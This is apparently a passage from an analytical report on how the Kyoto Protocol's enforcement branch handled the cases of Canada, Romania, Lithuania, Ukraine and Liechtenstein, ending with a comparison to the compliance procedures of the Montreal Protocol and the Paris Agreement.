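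## Canada, 2008–2012: a registry case followed by withdrawal

Canada came before the enforcement branch once, in 2008, because it was late in setting up its national registry. The branch closed that case in nine weeks without a penalty. Canada's much larger failure was that its emissions were far above its limit for 2008–2012. The branch never ruled on this because the government withdrew from the Protocol about two weeks before the period ended.

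### The missing registry

Reviewers visited Ottawa in November 2007 to check Canada's initial report. UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Canada* (2008) praises the country's system for estimating emissions and notes that officials answered every request for information. But Canada had no registry, and when the review was published on 11 April 2008, Canada still had no system connected to the international transaction log, the central computer system that checked transfers between registries.

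The branch took up the case on 2 May under the expedited procedure. According to UNFCCC's 2008 annual report on the Committee, Canada blamed the delay on its procurement procedures. These had begun only on 5 July 2007, after the government announced a domestic climate plan called Turning the Corner. Canada's report on its registry had been due six months before procurement began, so procurement explains how long the work took but not its late start.

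By the hearing on 14 June, Canada had built the registry and expected to start using it around the end of the year. Two days earlier, the secretariat had published an independent assessment that found the registry "sufficiently compliant", with minor limitations to fix before it went live. The four experts invited by the branch, including the two who had led the review in Ottawa, advised that this assessment and Canada's description would have been enough to show that the registry met the requirements. On 15 June the branch decided by consensus not to proceed further.

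Two months earlier, the branch had decided that a new inventory was not enough to clear Greece and had insisted on a visit. The difference is defensible because Greece had to show that its institutions would keep working after a change of staff, while a registry is mostly software, which an assessor can test against a published standard.

### Canada's objection to the record

On 11 July Canada asked the branch to change two conclusions in the decision. It wanted the branch to delete the conclusion that the state of its registry had "resulted in non-compliance" on the day the review report came out. It also wanted the branch to reword the conclusion that there were now enough facts "to avert a finding of non-compliance", so that it referred only to a question about the registry that was now resolved.

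Canada argued that because the rules made the branch responsible for deciding whether a country "is not in compliance", in the present tense, the branch had no authority to rule on past non-compliance. The argument has some force for penalties, since there is little point in ordering a plan to fix something that already works. But the branch had imposed no penalty, and it could not easily explain why it was dropping the case without describing what had changed. Canada's reading would also let a country break a rule for months with no record of the breach, provided it fixed the problem before the decision.

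The branch did not follow that reading later. According to the UNFCCC's 2012 annual report, it found that Slovakia's national system now met the rules, but that Slovakia had been in noncompliance because the system was partly impaired during an earlier review. The branch still required a plan.

The branch did not change the Canadian decision. At the branch chair's request, Canada was told that the case was over and that it could ask for its comments to be included in the Committee's annual report. Canada did so. The wording had not taken away any of Canada's rights, so the objection seems to have been about reputation. This gives some support to the Chayeses' view that governments care about their standing, even though this government had already been saying for two years that it would not implement the Protocol.

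### Emissions far above the limit

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, which allowed it to emit 2,792 million tonnes over the five years. UNFCCC's *Report of the in-depth review of the fifth national communication of Canada* (2011) gives its actual emissions for the first two years.

| | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Base-year emissions (1990) | 594 |
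| Kyoto limit, average for 2008–2012 | 558 |
| Emissions in 2008 | 732 |
| Emissions in 2009 | 690 |
| Projected average for 2008–2012 (21 percent above the base year) | about 719 |
| Canada's separate target for 2020 | 607 |

Canada used 51 percent of its five-year allowance in 2008 and 2009. If emissions had stayed at the 2009 level, it would have used up the rest by the end of 2011, a year before the period ended. These figures exclude forests and other land use. By the time the government gave notice of withdrawal, Canada could probably have met its limit only by buying units.

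The reviewers attributed the long-term growth mainly to a rising population, energy production for export and road transport. Emissions from the oil sands had nearly tripled since 1990, and those from light trucks and sport utility vehicles had doubled. The fall after 2007 resulted mostly from the financial crisis.

Canada's official position was inconsistent. In 2007 Parliament passed the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act, which expressed its will that the government carry out the treaty. In a 2009 plan, Environment Canada, the environment ministry, repeated the 6 percent target and said that Canada was meeting other Kyoto requirements, such as reporting. But ministers had said since 2006 that they would not implement the Protocol, and Canada told the reviewers who came in May 2011 that it did not plan to make significant use of the market mechanisms. With emissions so high, the government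 had in effect decided to miss its limit by not buying units. The government preferred its target under the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, a cut of 17 percent from the 2005 level by 2020, which would have left emissions about 9 percent above the annual average allowed under Kyoto.

### A warning after the decision to leave

In October 2011 the facilitative branch noted that a review of Canada's 2010 inventory submission pointed to a potential problem with meeting its emissions limit. The secretariat had published that review in April, according to IISD (2011), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. A blunter report followed on 10 November. In it, the reviewers of the national communication that Canada had submitted 21 months earlier noted "with strong concern" that the country might miss its limit.

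Canada had given notice of its withdrawal by the branch's next meeting, in February 2012. The branch still took up the case under its new early-warning arrangements, because Canada would remain a Party until December. On 9 February the chair, Khalid Abuleif, wrote to offer a dialogue and ask whether Canada wanted advice. Guy Saint-Jacques, Canada's chief climate negotiator, replied on 5 April that Canada would no longer be a Party when its compliance was assessed, so there was "little value in further engagement". Most of his letter described Canada's 2020 target and its other climate policies.

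Abuleif answered that Canada was still subject to the compliance procedures but acknowledged the refusal. The branch closed the matter in October and published the letters with Canada's agreement.

The branch could have written much sooner, since the April 2008 review had already put Canada's 2004 emissions 27 percent above the base year. But an earlier letter would probably not have changed the outcome, because Canada already knew that it could buy units and had decided against it. At most, the letter would have made the government defend its policy to other countries for longer, and ministers were already stating that policy openly.

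### The withdrawal and the $14 billion

Peter Kent, the environment minister, announced the withdrawal on 12 December 2011, just after returning from the UN climate conference in Durban. In a statement reproduced in Maclean's *Canada out of Kyoto*, he argued that the Protocol could not work because it did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. He also blamed the earlier Liberal government for signing the treaty with no intention of meeting the target. The Toronto Star's *Hitting Bottom* (2011), a critical commentary, called these reasons a "familiar chain of justifications".

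Kent said meeting the target for 2012 would equal taking every vehicle off Canada's roads, or closing down farming and cutting off the heat to every building. The first comparison is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' figures. Transport emitted 190 million tonnes in 2009, when Canada was 132 million tonnes above its annual average. If Kent meant making up the whole five-year excess in one year, removing the vehicles would have fallen far short.

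The realistic alternative was to buy units, which Kent described as a transfer of $14 billion from Canadian taxpayers to other countries, or $1,600 per family. Physics Today's *Canada to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol* (2011) gives $13.6 billion, probably the same estimate in US dollars. Kent did not show a calculation, but the projected excess of about 800 million tonnes implies a price of about $17 a tonne. The total was large, roughly 1 percent of Canada's annual output, but a rich country could have paid it.

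The $14 billion was an estimate of what it would cost Canada to comply. Kyoto had no fines, and a country that refused to buy units would have faced the 1.3 deduction, an action plan and a ban on selling units. Some newspapers still called the sum a penalty. China Daily (2011) reported that Canada had to give notice by the end of the year or be "legally bound to pay the penalty".

### Why a judgement had to wait

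A country could exceed its average annual allowance in every year of the period without breaking the rules, because the limit applied to the five-year total and the country could still buy units to cover the excess. The inventory for 2012 was not due until April 2014. The review and the 100 days for buying units came after that, so the enforcement branch could not expect to rule before 2015 on whether any country had exceeded its limit.

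Article 27 of the Protocol let a country give notice of withdrawal at any time once the treaty had been in force for it for three years, and the withdrawal took effect one year later. A government that realised in 2011 that it would miss its limit could therefore leave long before anyone judged whether it had complied.

The five-year period made sense because Canada's emissions varied with the weather and the economy, and a five-year total kept one cold winter from putting a country in breach. An interim check could have kept most of this flexibility. For example, if countries had needed to hold units for their emissions to date, the inventory Canada submitted in 2011 would have shown that it was about 305 million tonnes over its share for the first two years. The enforcement branch could then have acted before Canada gave notice of withdrawal.

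### What leaving did to the branch's jurisdiction

Canada's notice of withdrawal reached the UN on 15 December 2011 and took effect exactly a year later. The Protocol had no rule on which obligations survived a withdrawal, so the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applied. UNFCCC's *Canada’s withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014), a paper by the secretariat, sets out the relevant rule that a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it but keeps any obligation "created through the execution of the treaty" before it left.

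Canada had a strong case that it had no such obligation on its emissions. When it left, the period was not over and it could still have bought enough units to comply, so it had not yet legally exceeded its limit. The secretariat quotes the Legal Response Initiative, which gives legal advice on climate negotiations, as concluding that the branch would have no jurisdiction over the limit, "save perhaps a declaration of non-compliance". If Canada had given notice in January 2012, its withdrawal would have taken effect after the period ended, and other countries could have argued more convincingly that it still had to comply for all five years.

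Other treaties deal with this problem expressly. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a departing state keeps the financial and contractual obligations it accrued while it was a party. A similar clause in the Kyoto Protocol would have strengthened the branch's claim to jurisdiction but given it little to enforce. Canada would have had no assigned amount for the next period to reduce, it was already disconnected from the trading system, and the branch could do nothing if Canada refused to write a plan.

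The enforcement branch discussed the withdrawal in July 2013, but several members thought it was outside their mandate. In 2014 the branch asked whether reviewers should have used the Kyoto rules for Canada's 2011 and 2012 inventories, because Canada had been a Kyoto Party for all but the last two weeks of those years. Canada had sent the inventories under the climate convention, to which it still belonged, and had left out the extra information Kyoto required. UNFCCC's 2014 annual report records this discussion, which the branch sent to the team reviewing the 2012 figures.

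That team used the convention's rules, which did not provide for raising a question of implementation. The branch therefore closed the matter in 2015, according to the UNFCCC's annual report for that year. The reviewers' choice of guidelines had settled a dispute about the branch's jurisdiction, although the system was meant to keep reviewers from making legal judgements.

### Whether penalties drove Canada out

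*Canada pulls Kyoto plug* (Park, 2011), a report in the trade newspaper Petroleum News, presents the withdrawal as a response to $14 billion in penalties. The timing gives this account some support. Canada could have given notice at any time since February 2008, but it waited until the last month in which a notice could take effect before the commitment period ended. It could also have avoided a second emissions limit without leaving, by declining to accept one, so the main legal advantage of leaving was to escape a judgement on whether it had met the first.

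But that judgement would have done Canada very little harm. Nobody could have forced it to buy units. The 1.3 deduction was a weak threat because, as Gillenwater had pointed out in *The Treaty Compliance Challenge* (2010), governments had not negotiated limits for the next period. Canada had no units to spare, so losing the right to sell them would not have hurt it. The likely result was a public declaration of noncompliance in about 2015 and a demand for a plan, which Canada could have ignored. Kent said the withdrawal "formalizes what we have said since 2006".

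The government had rejected the treaty before the enforcement branch heard its first case, so penalties do not explain why Canada missed its limit. They may help explain why it formally withdrew instead of staying and ignoring the limit. A government that had contested two sentences about its registry had reason to avoid a finding that it had exceeded its limit by hundreds of millions of tonnes. Withdrawing also appeared to save the $14 billion, although the government had shown no intention of spending it.

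A heavier penalty might only have given Canada a stronger reason to leave, because the Protocol did not penalize withdrawal. The threat of suspension from the market had put pressure on Greece, but it meant little to Canada, whose government did not plan to use the market.

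## Romania, Lithuania and Ukraine: requests for advice instead of enforcement

Other governments before the enforcement branch wanted to stay in the Protocol and keep their trading rights. Romania and Lithuania in 2011, and Ukraine in 2016, asked for their cases to be sent to the facilitative branch. The enforcement branch refused all three for essentially the same reason.

| | Romania | Lithuania | Ukraine |
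|---|---|---|---|
| What had failed | Emissions inventory, especially for forests | Data collection, punctuality and forest records | Registry connection and final accounts for 2008–2012 |
| Cause the country gave | At first none, later a lack of money and staff | Unspecified problems with the old system | Abolition of the agency that ran the registry |
| What it wanted besides referral | An end to the case | An end to the case, or a delay until the next review | A delay until it had reconnected the registry |
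| Final decision | 27 August 2011 | 21 December 2011 | 7 September 2016 |
| Suspension from trading | 321 days | 308 days | None |

### Romania's denial and later explanation

Romania's case arose from the inventory it submitted in 2010. The simplest way to estimate emissions is to multiply the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by a standard factor. Under the guidelines, countries should generally use more exact methods, based on national data, for their largest sources. According to the final decision in the UNFCCC case file, Romania had not used such methods for most of its largest sources and had left out many smaller ones. It also reported that managed forests offset 23.4 percent of its emissions, but the method behind that figure did not reflect conditions in the country. Earlier reviewers had repeatedly asked for substantial improvements.

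At a hearing on 7 July 2011, Romania described five studies it had started and a planned increase in staff. It said it had provided or committed all the money. The invited experts thought the studies could solve the problems but had too little information to be sure. The next day the branch made a preliminary finding of noncompliance and noted that Romania had acknowledged "challenges" with its inventory.

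Romania objected to that remark, insisting in its *Further Written Submission from Romania* (2011) that "no such challenges or difficulties exist". Yet in the same document it asked for a referral to the facilitative branch, whose job was to help countries in difficulty. Romania also argued that the reviewers should have considered the cause and degree of each problem before raising a question of implementation. The enforcement branch answered that the compliance rules already dealt with cause by "applying different consequences to different categories of non-compliance", which meant it would not consider why a particular country had failed.

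Romania changed its account after it lost. The Government of Romania's *Plan Pursuant to Final Decision* (2011) attributed most of the failures to missing national data, a lack of money for studies and "restricted human capacity" at the country's environmental protection agency. This was probably closer to the truth, but it came too late to support the request for referral. A government facing suspension had good reason not to admit a weakness, even though admitting it was the best argument for getting help.

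The plan also suggests that Romania could overcome the shortage once it made the inventory a priority. According to the plan, the government approved a larger inventory team in June and July 2011, and hiring followed in August, just after the case began. Reviewers visited from 26 September to 1 October and found that the system now performed its required functions. Their report came out in February 2012, and Romania asked for reinstatement in March. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under Paragraph 2 of Section X Concerning the Request for Reinstatement* (2012) restored Romania's rights on 13 July, although the country had not finished everything in its plan. The suspension therefore lasted more than nine months after the reviewers' visit.

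### Lithuania's request to wait

The reviewers examined Lithuania's 2010 inventory in the same week of September 2010 as Romania's, but their report did not reach the Committee until September 2011. They found that Lithuania had too little capacity to collect data, reported late and left gaps in its figures. It also could not identify which land its forestry figures covered. The Protocol had separate rules for new forests and for the management of existing ones, so without clear boundaries Lithuania might count the same carbon twice.

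Lithuania was more candid than Romania. According to the UNFCCC case file, it acknowledged that problems had kept its old system from working fully in 2010. It had begun an overhaul early that year and expected to appoint more staff by the end of 2011. Lithuania said another review team, which visited in autumn 2011, had found all the mandatory elements of a national system in place. It asked the enforcement branch to close the case, wait for that team's draft report, or refer the case.

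Lithuania's request to wait was reasonable, because the branch was judging an inventory more than a year old when newer evidence was almost ready. But the branch held that its expedited procedure did not allow a deferral, and that a slow review was not "an exonerating or a mitigating factor". Lithuania also conceded that it still could not identify all the forest land, and the experts said that only a review of a later inventory could show that it had fixed the problem. However, the branch gave Lithuania six months to submit its plan instead of the usual three.

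Lithuania submitted the plan in March 2012 and regained its rights on 24 October, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Lithuania under the Kyoto Protocol*. The branch had ruled on a reinstatement request on 14 July, presumably against Lithuania.

### Ukraine's registry and the abolished agency

Ukraine made the clearest claim of incapacity. It said that for most of 2015 no public body had the authority to pay for its registry.

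Ukraine's *Written Submission from Ukraine* (2016) explains how this happened. The State Environmental Investments Agency had run the registry since 2008 and hired a private company, Softline, to maintain it. Budget law allowed only one-year contracts. In September 2014 the cabinet decided to abolish the agency and give its work to the environment ministry. When parliament passed the 2015 budget that December, the agency could no longer propose spending on the registry and the ministry could not yet do so. The budget therefore included no money for the maintenance contract.

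In January 2015 the ministry requested the legal change it needed to take over the registry. Two other ministries had to agree, and a third had to check the text. The proposal reached the cabinet in April and was adopted on 12 August. Softline had kept the registry connected for seven months without a contract. It warned the ministry in July and disconnected the registry on 3 August, nine days before the ministry gained authority over it.

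Ukraine had until 18 November 2015 to retire units against its emissions for 2008–2012. On 12 November the ministry asked the secretariat to carry out the transactions on Ukraine's behalf. The secretariat replied that it had no mandate to do so, and the deadline passed. The registry's hardware and software belonged to the agency, not the ministry, until 2 July 2016.

Ukraine had emitted 1,999 million tonnes and retired no units. But the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Preliminary Finding* (2016) notes that Ukraine appeared to have held enough units in August 2015 to cover all its emissions, so the enforcement branch said it could not determine whether Ukraine had broken its emissions limit. If the branch had treated the whole amount as an excess, the 1.3 rule would have produced a deduction of about 2,600 million tonnes. Instead, it found noncompliance only with the accounting and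 reporting rules, and proposed a suspension because Ukraine had no working registry.

Ukraine had mentioned "technical, organisational and financial problems" in a letter in March 2016, but it neither made a submission nor asked for a hearing before the preliminary finding on 21 June. Its full explanation and its request for referral arrived on 22 July. Ukraine's ambassador in Berlin then informed the Committee that Ukraine had reconnected the registry on 3 August, exactly a year after losing the connection (Melnyk, 2016). The enforcement branch dropped the proposed suspension but still declared noncompliance and ordered a plan.

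Ukraine's account is detailed and credible, and the secretariat's refusal to act supports it. The ministry could not sign the contract or operate equipment it did not own, but the Ukrainian state had created this obstacle and had the power to remove it. The cabinet could have kept the agency running until the handover was complete, and it took four months to approve the change the ministry needed. The government attributed the failure to its own restructuring and to gaps in the law on transferring functions between public bodies, not to the fighting that had begun in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

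### The meaning of "where appropriate"

The rules allowed referral "where appropriate". The enforcement branch decided that referral was not appropriate for Romania while a national system had "unresolved problems pertaining to language of a mandatory nature", meaning rules that say what a country shall do, as opposed to recommendations. The branch gave Lithuania the same reason. The final decision on Ukraine in the UNFCCC file cites both precedents but omits the reference to national systems. The branch thus extended its reason to every kind of mandatory requirement, without explaining why.

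This reading has a good case behind it when a country can still trade. If the facilitative branch had taken over Romania's case, Romania might have gone on selling units while its forest figures were unreliable. Unrestricted referral would also have weakened the division of work between the branches, since the facilitative branch's specific mandate, as summarised in the UNFCCC's 2017 review, covered questions "other than those addressed by the enforcement branch". And a firm rule spared the enforcement branch from deciding, in a few weeks, which governments had a good enough excuse.

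However, this reading leaves the referral rule with almost no use. Review teams raise a question of implementation when they find an unresolved problem with a mandatory requirement, and Ukraine's reviewers explained their question in nearly the same words. Almost every case therefore fails the branch's test on arrival, and a country can pass only by solving the problem it wanted help with. The drafters can hardly have meant that, because they allowed referral at any stage. The phrase "where appropriate" also calls for a judgement about the particular case, but the branch applied a general rule without discussing the cause of the failure.

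The concern about trading justified refusing Romania and Lithuania, but it was a weak reason to refuse Ukraine, because the branch itself decided not to suspend Ukraine. Ukraine's remaining problem was an overdue accounting step, which it could no longer take because no procedure existed for retiring units after the deadline. A better reason for refusing would have been that Ukraine needed a decision from the meeting of the Parties more than it needed advice.

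The enforcement branch might also have declared the country noncompliant, suspended it, and then referred it to the facilitative branch for help fixing the problems. The rules did not clearly provide for this, but it would have protected buyers while the facilitative branch helped. It would not have satisfied governments that wanted a referral to avoid a declaration of noncompliance.

### What the facilitative branch could have added

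The enforcement branch gave some advice on the plans it ordered. It commented on Romania's plan in November 2011, for instance, and made recommendations on a progress report the following February. But it left the country to find the staff, money and expertise. Its other cases followed much the same course:

- Bulgaria, whose 2010 case also concerned its national system, regained full eligibility in February 2011, according to IISD.
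- Ukraine had an earlier case over its national system. It submitted a plan and regained its rights on 9 March 2012, about five months after the final decision, as the Climate Litigation Database records.
- Slovakia had to write a plan in 2012 even though its national system was working again.

The facilitative branch could have looked for another government to lend Romania or Lithuania forestry specialists, or to pay for the studies Romania lacked. A referral to the branch would also have given it a formal question of implementation to consider, removing the branch's doubts about issuing formal recommendations. But Romania's government said it had already found the funds by the time it asked for a referral. Help from another government would have been more useful between 2007 and 2010, when successive reviews were finding the same weaknesses.

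The facilitative branch's best opportunity to help Ukraine came when the registry went offline, 107 days before the deadline for retiring units. The branch had concluded in 2011 that it could approach a country without a question of implementation. It could have looked for a donor to pay Softline, or asked another country's registry staff to advise on a temporary arrangement. It could not have authorised the secretariat to act for Ukraine, but the Committee could have raised the lack of a procedure for this with governments when they met in Paris at the end of November 2015. The enforcement branch raised it in September 2016, and governments dealt with it at their next session.

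Advice could also have addressed the one-year contracts that had helped cause Ukraine's failure, which the Government of Ukraine's *Plan* (2016) did not cover. The plan's remaining steps were to retire the units and resubmit the final report. According to the plan, Ukraine would need up to 120 days to hire a registry contractor again if the transactions slipped into 2017. The enforcement branch accepted the plan on 21 December 2016, although it had required Greece to show how its system would keep working through a change of contractor.

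The transactions were indeed delayed and were still pending at the end of March 2017. Ukraine reported them complete on 30 June and resubmitted its final report on 4 July, and reviewers confirmed that it had retired enough units to cover its emissions. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision on Resolution of the Question of Implementation* (2017) closed the case on 6 September, almost two years after the deadline, which Ukraine had missed even though the units were already in its account.

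## Liechtenstein, 2024–2025: an emissions commitment missed through administrative failure

Ukraine's problem came up again in 2024, this time with Liechtenstein, a country of about 40,000 people. Liechtenstein had enough units in its account to cover all its emissions, but it missed the deadline for using them. The enforcement branch found Liechtenstein in breach of its emissions limit, although it had treated Ukraine's failure as a breach of the accounting rules.

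### Holding units and retiring them

A country proved that it had met its limit by retiring one unit for every tonne it had emitted. Retirement permanently moved a unit from the holding account, where the country could still sell it, to a retirement account, so that no one could use it twice. Reviewers compared a country's emissions only with the units in its retirement account. A country that had emitted 100 tonnes and held 120 units, but had retired none, was 100 tonnes over its limit.

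For the second commitment period, 2013 to 2020, countries had until 9 September 2023 to buy any units they lacked and retire enough to cover their emissions. Liechtenstein had emitted 1,558,777 tonnes over the eight years, about as much as Canada emitted every 20 hours in 2009. According to the final decision in the UNFCCC case file, Liechtenstein held more than enough units on the day of the deadline. But it had not moved any into its retirement account, so it had formally exceeded its limit by the full amount of its emissions.

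### An empty post and a lost login

Liechtenstein first told the reviewers that changes in its registry system had made it miss the deadline. When the enforcement branch took up the case, Liechtenstein sent no written reply and did not ask for a hearing. However, a representative attended one of the branch's meetings and said Liechtenstein was ready to retire the units as soon as it could. In January 2025, it sent the branch the general list of causes recorded in the final decision.

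Liechtenstein's *Action plan to address non-compliance with the Kyoto Protocol (Second Commitment Period)* (2025) gives the fullest account of the failure. The registry administrator's post had been vacant for more than five months, so the previous administrator never handed over to the next one. The new team could not log in to the registry and wrongly assumed that someone had already retired the units.

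This account is believable, mainly because Liechtenstein had nothing to gain from keeping the units. It already owned them, so retiring them would have cost nothing. No country could sell units after the September deadline, and there was no third commitment period in which to use them. A government that wanted to profit from its spare units would have retired what it owed and sold the rest before the deadline.

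It is less clear whether this counts as incapacity. For some months the responsible office could not access its own registry, which is about as literal an inability to comply as the Committee ever saw. But Liechtenstein is a rich country, and according to the plan it had doubled its climate staff by the end of 2023. Its mistake was much like Greece's in 2007, in that people with essential knowledge left and nobody had arranged for them to pass it on.

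### The course of the case

Nearly 37 weeks passed between the bureau's allocation and the final decision.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September 2023 | Deadline for retiring units |
| 24 October 2023 | Liechtenstein submits its final report for the period |
| 24 May 2024 | The bureau allocates the question to the enforcement branch |
| 31 October 2024 | Preliminary finding of noncompliance |
| 3 January 2025 | Liechtenstein's first written submission to the branch |
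| 4 February 2025 | Final decision |
| 7 May 2025 | Liechtenstein submits its action plan |
| 2 June 2025 | The branch approves the plan |
| 23 June 2025 | The branch makes an exceptional arrangement for late retirement |
| 9 September 2025 | Liechtenstein retires the units |
| 22 September 2025 | The branch formally closes the case, by consensus |

An early warning would have helped more than all of this, but the facilitative branch could not easily give one. Under its own arrangements, it could act only in response to a review report, and the review that found the empty retirement account examined a report that Liechtenstein had submitted six weeks after the deadline. The secretariat ran the international transaction log and could presumably see that Liechtenstein had retired nothing. But a warning would have had to come well before the deadline, because Liechtenstein did not fix its access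 to the registry until the last quarter of 2023.

### The heaviest finding, and why Ukraine escaped it

Liechtenstein's case appears to be the only one in which the enforcement branch found that a country had exceeded its emissions limit. The branch's findings against Greece, Romania and Lithuania concerned reporting, and its finding against Croatia concerned how the limit was calculated. Canada left the Protocol before the branch could rule on its emissions. In November 2025 governments noted that every country with a limit for the second commitment period had met it, so no other case from those years can still be pending.

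Liechtenstein is the only country to have incurred the Protocol's heaviest consequences. It had stayed within its emissions allowance but forgot to complete a transaction. Canada has no such finding against it, although its emissions were hundreds of millions of tonnes too high.

The finding is also hard to reconcile with the branch's treatment of Ukraine in 2016. Like Liechtenstein, Ukraine had retired no units but seemed to have had enough. The branch said it could not determine whether Ukraine had exceeded its limit. In Liechtenstein's case, the branch knew exactly how many units the country held but decided that only the number retired mattered. By that test, Ukraine would have been about two billion tonnes over its limit.

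The Liechtenstein decision does not discuss the Ukrainian one. Part of the reason may be that the question came with an express conclusion from Liechtenstein's reviewers that its emissions exceeded the units in its retirement account. The stakes were also different. In 2016, when Ukraine's case was decided, a second commitment period was under way, and a deduction of 2.6 billion tonnes would have been absurd. By 2025, a strict reading had almost no consequences for Liechtenstein. This difference may have influenced the members, but that is only a guess.

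The strict reading is legally better. If holding enough units were sufficient, a country could wait until reviewers complained before giving any up, and the deadline would mean little. But although the list of consequences was fixed, which one applied depended heavily on how the branch labelled the failure. The same omission could lead to a request for a plan or to the loss of units covering more than the country's entire emissions.

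### Consequences with nothing to act on

The enforcement branch applied all three consequences for exceeding a limit. The decision sets the deduction at 1.3 times the excess emissions but doesn't give the tonnage. If all of Liechtenstein's emissions counted as excess, the deduction was about 2.03 million tonnes.

There was no third commitment period, so the deduction could have mattered only if governments had later agreed to one and Liechtenstein had accepted an emissions limit for it. Even then, the size of the deduction would have been open to dispute. Liechtenstein later retired the units needed to cover its shortfall, so deducting the full 2.03 million tonnes as well would have counted the same emissions twice. The largest defensible deduction would have been the extra 30 percent, or about 468,000 tonnes.

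The branch did not settle whether the deduction still stands. In the decision that closed the case, in the UNFCCC file, it concluded only that there was no longer a question of implementation. The most natural reading is that the deduction lapsed, since it was set at 1.3 times the excess and late retirement had reduced the excess to zero. The deduction could instead still stand, but that would make a difference only if governments revived the Kyoto limits, which nobody expects.

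The second consequence, a ban on selling units, also had no practical effect. The branch acknowledged in a footnote to its preliminary finding that Liechtenstein would be unable to sell units even after reinstatement, because trading had ended for everyone.

The action plan was the only consequence left with any practical effect. Such plans normally dealt with a country's next limit, but Liechtenstein had none, so the branch asked it to explain how it would meet the limit it had already missed. This was a sensible adaptation that made the plan a way to correct the original failure.

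### The enforcement branch as adviser

From then on the branch dealt with Liechtenstein much as the facilitative branch might have done. It assessed the plan in 26 days, within its four-week target, whereas Greece waited almost twelve weeks in 2008. UNFCCC's *Decision on the Review and Assessment of the Plan* (2025) commended Liechtenstein for its progress, urged it to finish the remaining measures and invited a first progress report within two weeks. Liechtenstein sent the report on time, and its representatives discussed it with the branch's members on 23 June.

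Liechtenstein could not remove the remaining obstacle itself, because the transaction log no longer accepted retirements for a period whose deadline had passed. Since the review, Liechtenstein had been offering to retire the units once the log allowed it. Yet in both its preliminary and final decisions, the branch said that Liechtenstein had to ensure that its registry could retire enough units, as if the problem were in that registry.

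At its June meeting, the branch addressed the obstacle by inviting the log's administrator to facilitate the retirement of 1,558,777 units "on an exceptional basis", according to the meeting report in the UNFCCC file. It asked Liechtenstein to report back by 11 August. Liechtenstein's next report came two weeks after that date, and the retirement went through on 9 September, exactly two years after the original deadline and one day before the branch's next meeting. The branch took no action over the delay and declared itself satisfied.

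The branch cited no rule that allowed it to reopen the log. In 2015 the secretariat had told Ukraine that it had no mandate to carry out such transactions, and in 2016 the branch had raised this gap in the rules with governments. In 2025 the branch acted without waiting for governments to address the gap. The arrangement harmed no one, since the units could no longer be sold and the retirement brought the accounts into line with Liechtenstein's emissions. Governments accepted the result two months later.

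If the branch had the power to do this in June 2025, it could probably have done it in 2024, when Liechtenstein's representative made the same offer in person. The branch had ended a case early before, when it dropped its case against Canada over its registry once the registry was nearly ready. The comparison is imperfect because Canada had a continuing duty to run a registry, while Liechtenstein had missed a fixed deadline that it could no longer meet. But even if a finding was unavoidable, the branch could have arranged the retirement at the same time and saved most of a year.

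The procedure did little to bring about the repairs inside Liechtenstein's government. According to the timetable in its plan, the government had hired the extra staff, restored access to the registry and assigned oversight of the work by the end of 2023, about five months before the case reached the Committee. It redesigned its internal procedures early in 2024. The threat of a penalty may have sped up some later measures, such as staff training and written instructions for the registry, but Liechtenstein was already willing to comply.

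The facilitative branch did not supply the practical help either. Liechtenstein consulted registry administrators in other countries, contacted small states such as Monaco to exchange experience, and considered a support contract with Austria. It prepared a trial run of the retirement with the EU's registry team and the staff of the transaction log. The facilitative branch could have arranged contacts of this kind, perhaps before the deadline. It probably could not have got the log reopened, because it could only advise and recommend. Liechtenstein most needed a body with enough authority to approve an exception, and in the Kyoto system that was either the enforcement branch or the meeting of the Parties.

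### The end of the Committee's work

The enforcement branch resolved the case at its meeting on 10 September 2025. It had no other questions to consider and expected none, so at the same meeting it proposed that the Committee meet only if the bureau saw a need. The plenary adopted this arrangement the next day. The branch also wanted governments to consider the future of the Committee, "including its possible termination", according to the UNFCCC report of the meeting.

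Governments considered the recommendation in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025 but postponed a decision. According to UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026), they thanked the Committee for twenty years of work and agreed to continue discussing its future in November 2026. The report also shows that they elected eleven members and alternates to the two branches at the same session, although neither branch had a meeting planned.

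At the Belém session, governments decided to shut down the transaction log on 31 March 2026 and end countries' access to their registries on the same day, because countries were making fewer and fewer transactions and registries were expensive to maintain. Liechtenstein had finished retiring its emissions units less than seven months before that became impossible. The closure also removed most of what the enforcement branch had existed to protect, since there were no longer any buyers who needed to rely on a seller's accounts.

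The Committee's report was on the agenda again when governments met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 (UNFCCC's session web page, *CMP 21*). The talks ended on 22 November, two days late, after governments failed to agree on an overarching political decision (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*). It is unclear whether governments decided to abolish the Committee or put the question off for another year.

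## The Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement: treaties with a single compliance committee

Two other environmental treaties each use a single committee to handle noncompliance. The committee of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, can recommend anything from financial help to the suspension of treaty rights. The Paris Agreement's committee can advise and question countries but can't penalise them.

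### The Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee

Governments adopted the ozone treaty's procedure in 1992, after a two-year trial of an interim version. The procedure, set out in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, allows a case to begin in three ways. A country can report concerns about another country if it supplies corroborating information. The treaty's secretariat can raise a possible failure to comply that it notices in its own work, after giving the country three months to respond. A country can also report itself if it can't comply despite its best efforts. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the secretariat could not open a case, and no country ever reported itself.

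The Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee consists of ten countries elected for two years, whereas the members of Kyoto's committee served as individuals. It looks for an "amicable solution" and makes recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, the assembly of all member countries, which decides. A country can take part in the discussion of its own case but not in drafting or adopting the recommendations.

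The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists the available measures under three headings:

- A: assistance, including money, technology, training and help with collecting data
- B: cautions
- C: suspension of rights and privileges under the treaty, including those concerning trade and funding

No rule ties a particular failure to a particular measure, and the Meeting can apply several measures at once. When a country fails persistently, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/10* (1998) also requires the committee to consider the country's circumstances and any progress it has made. Kyoto's enforcement branch had to apply a fixed list of measures whatever the cause of the failure.

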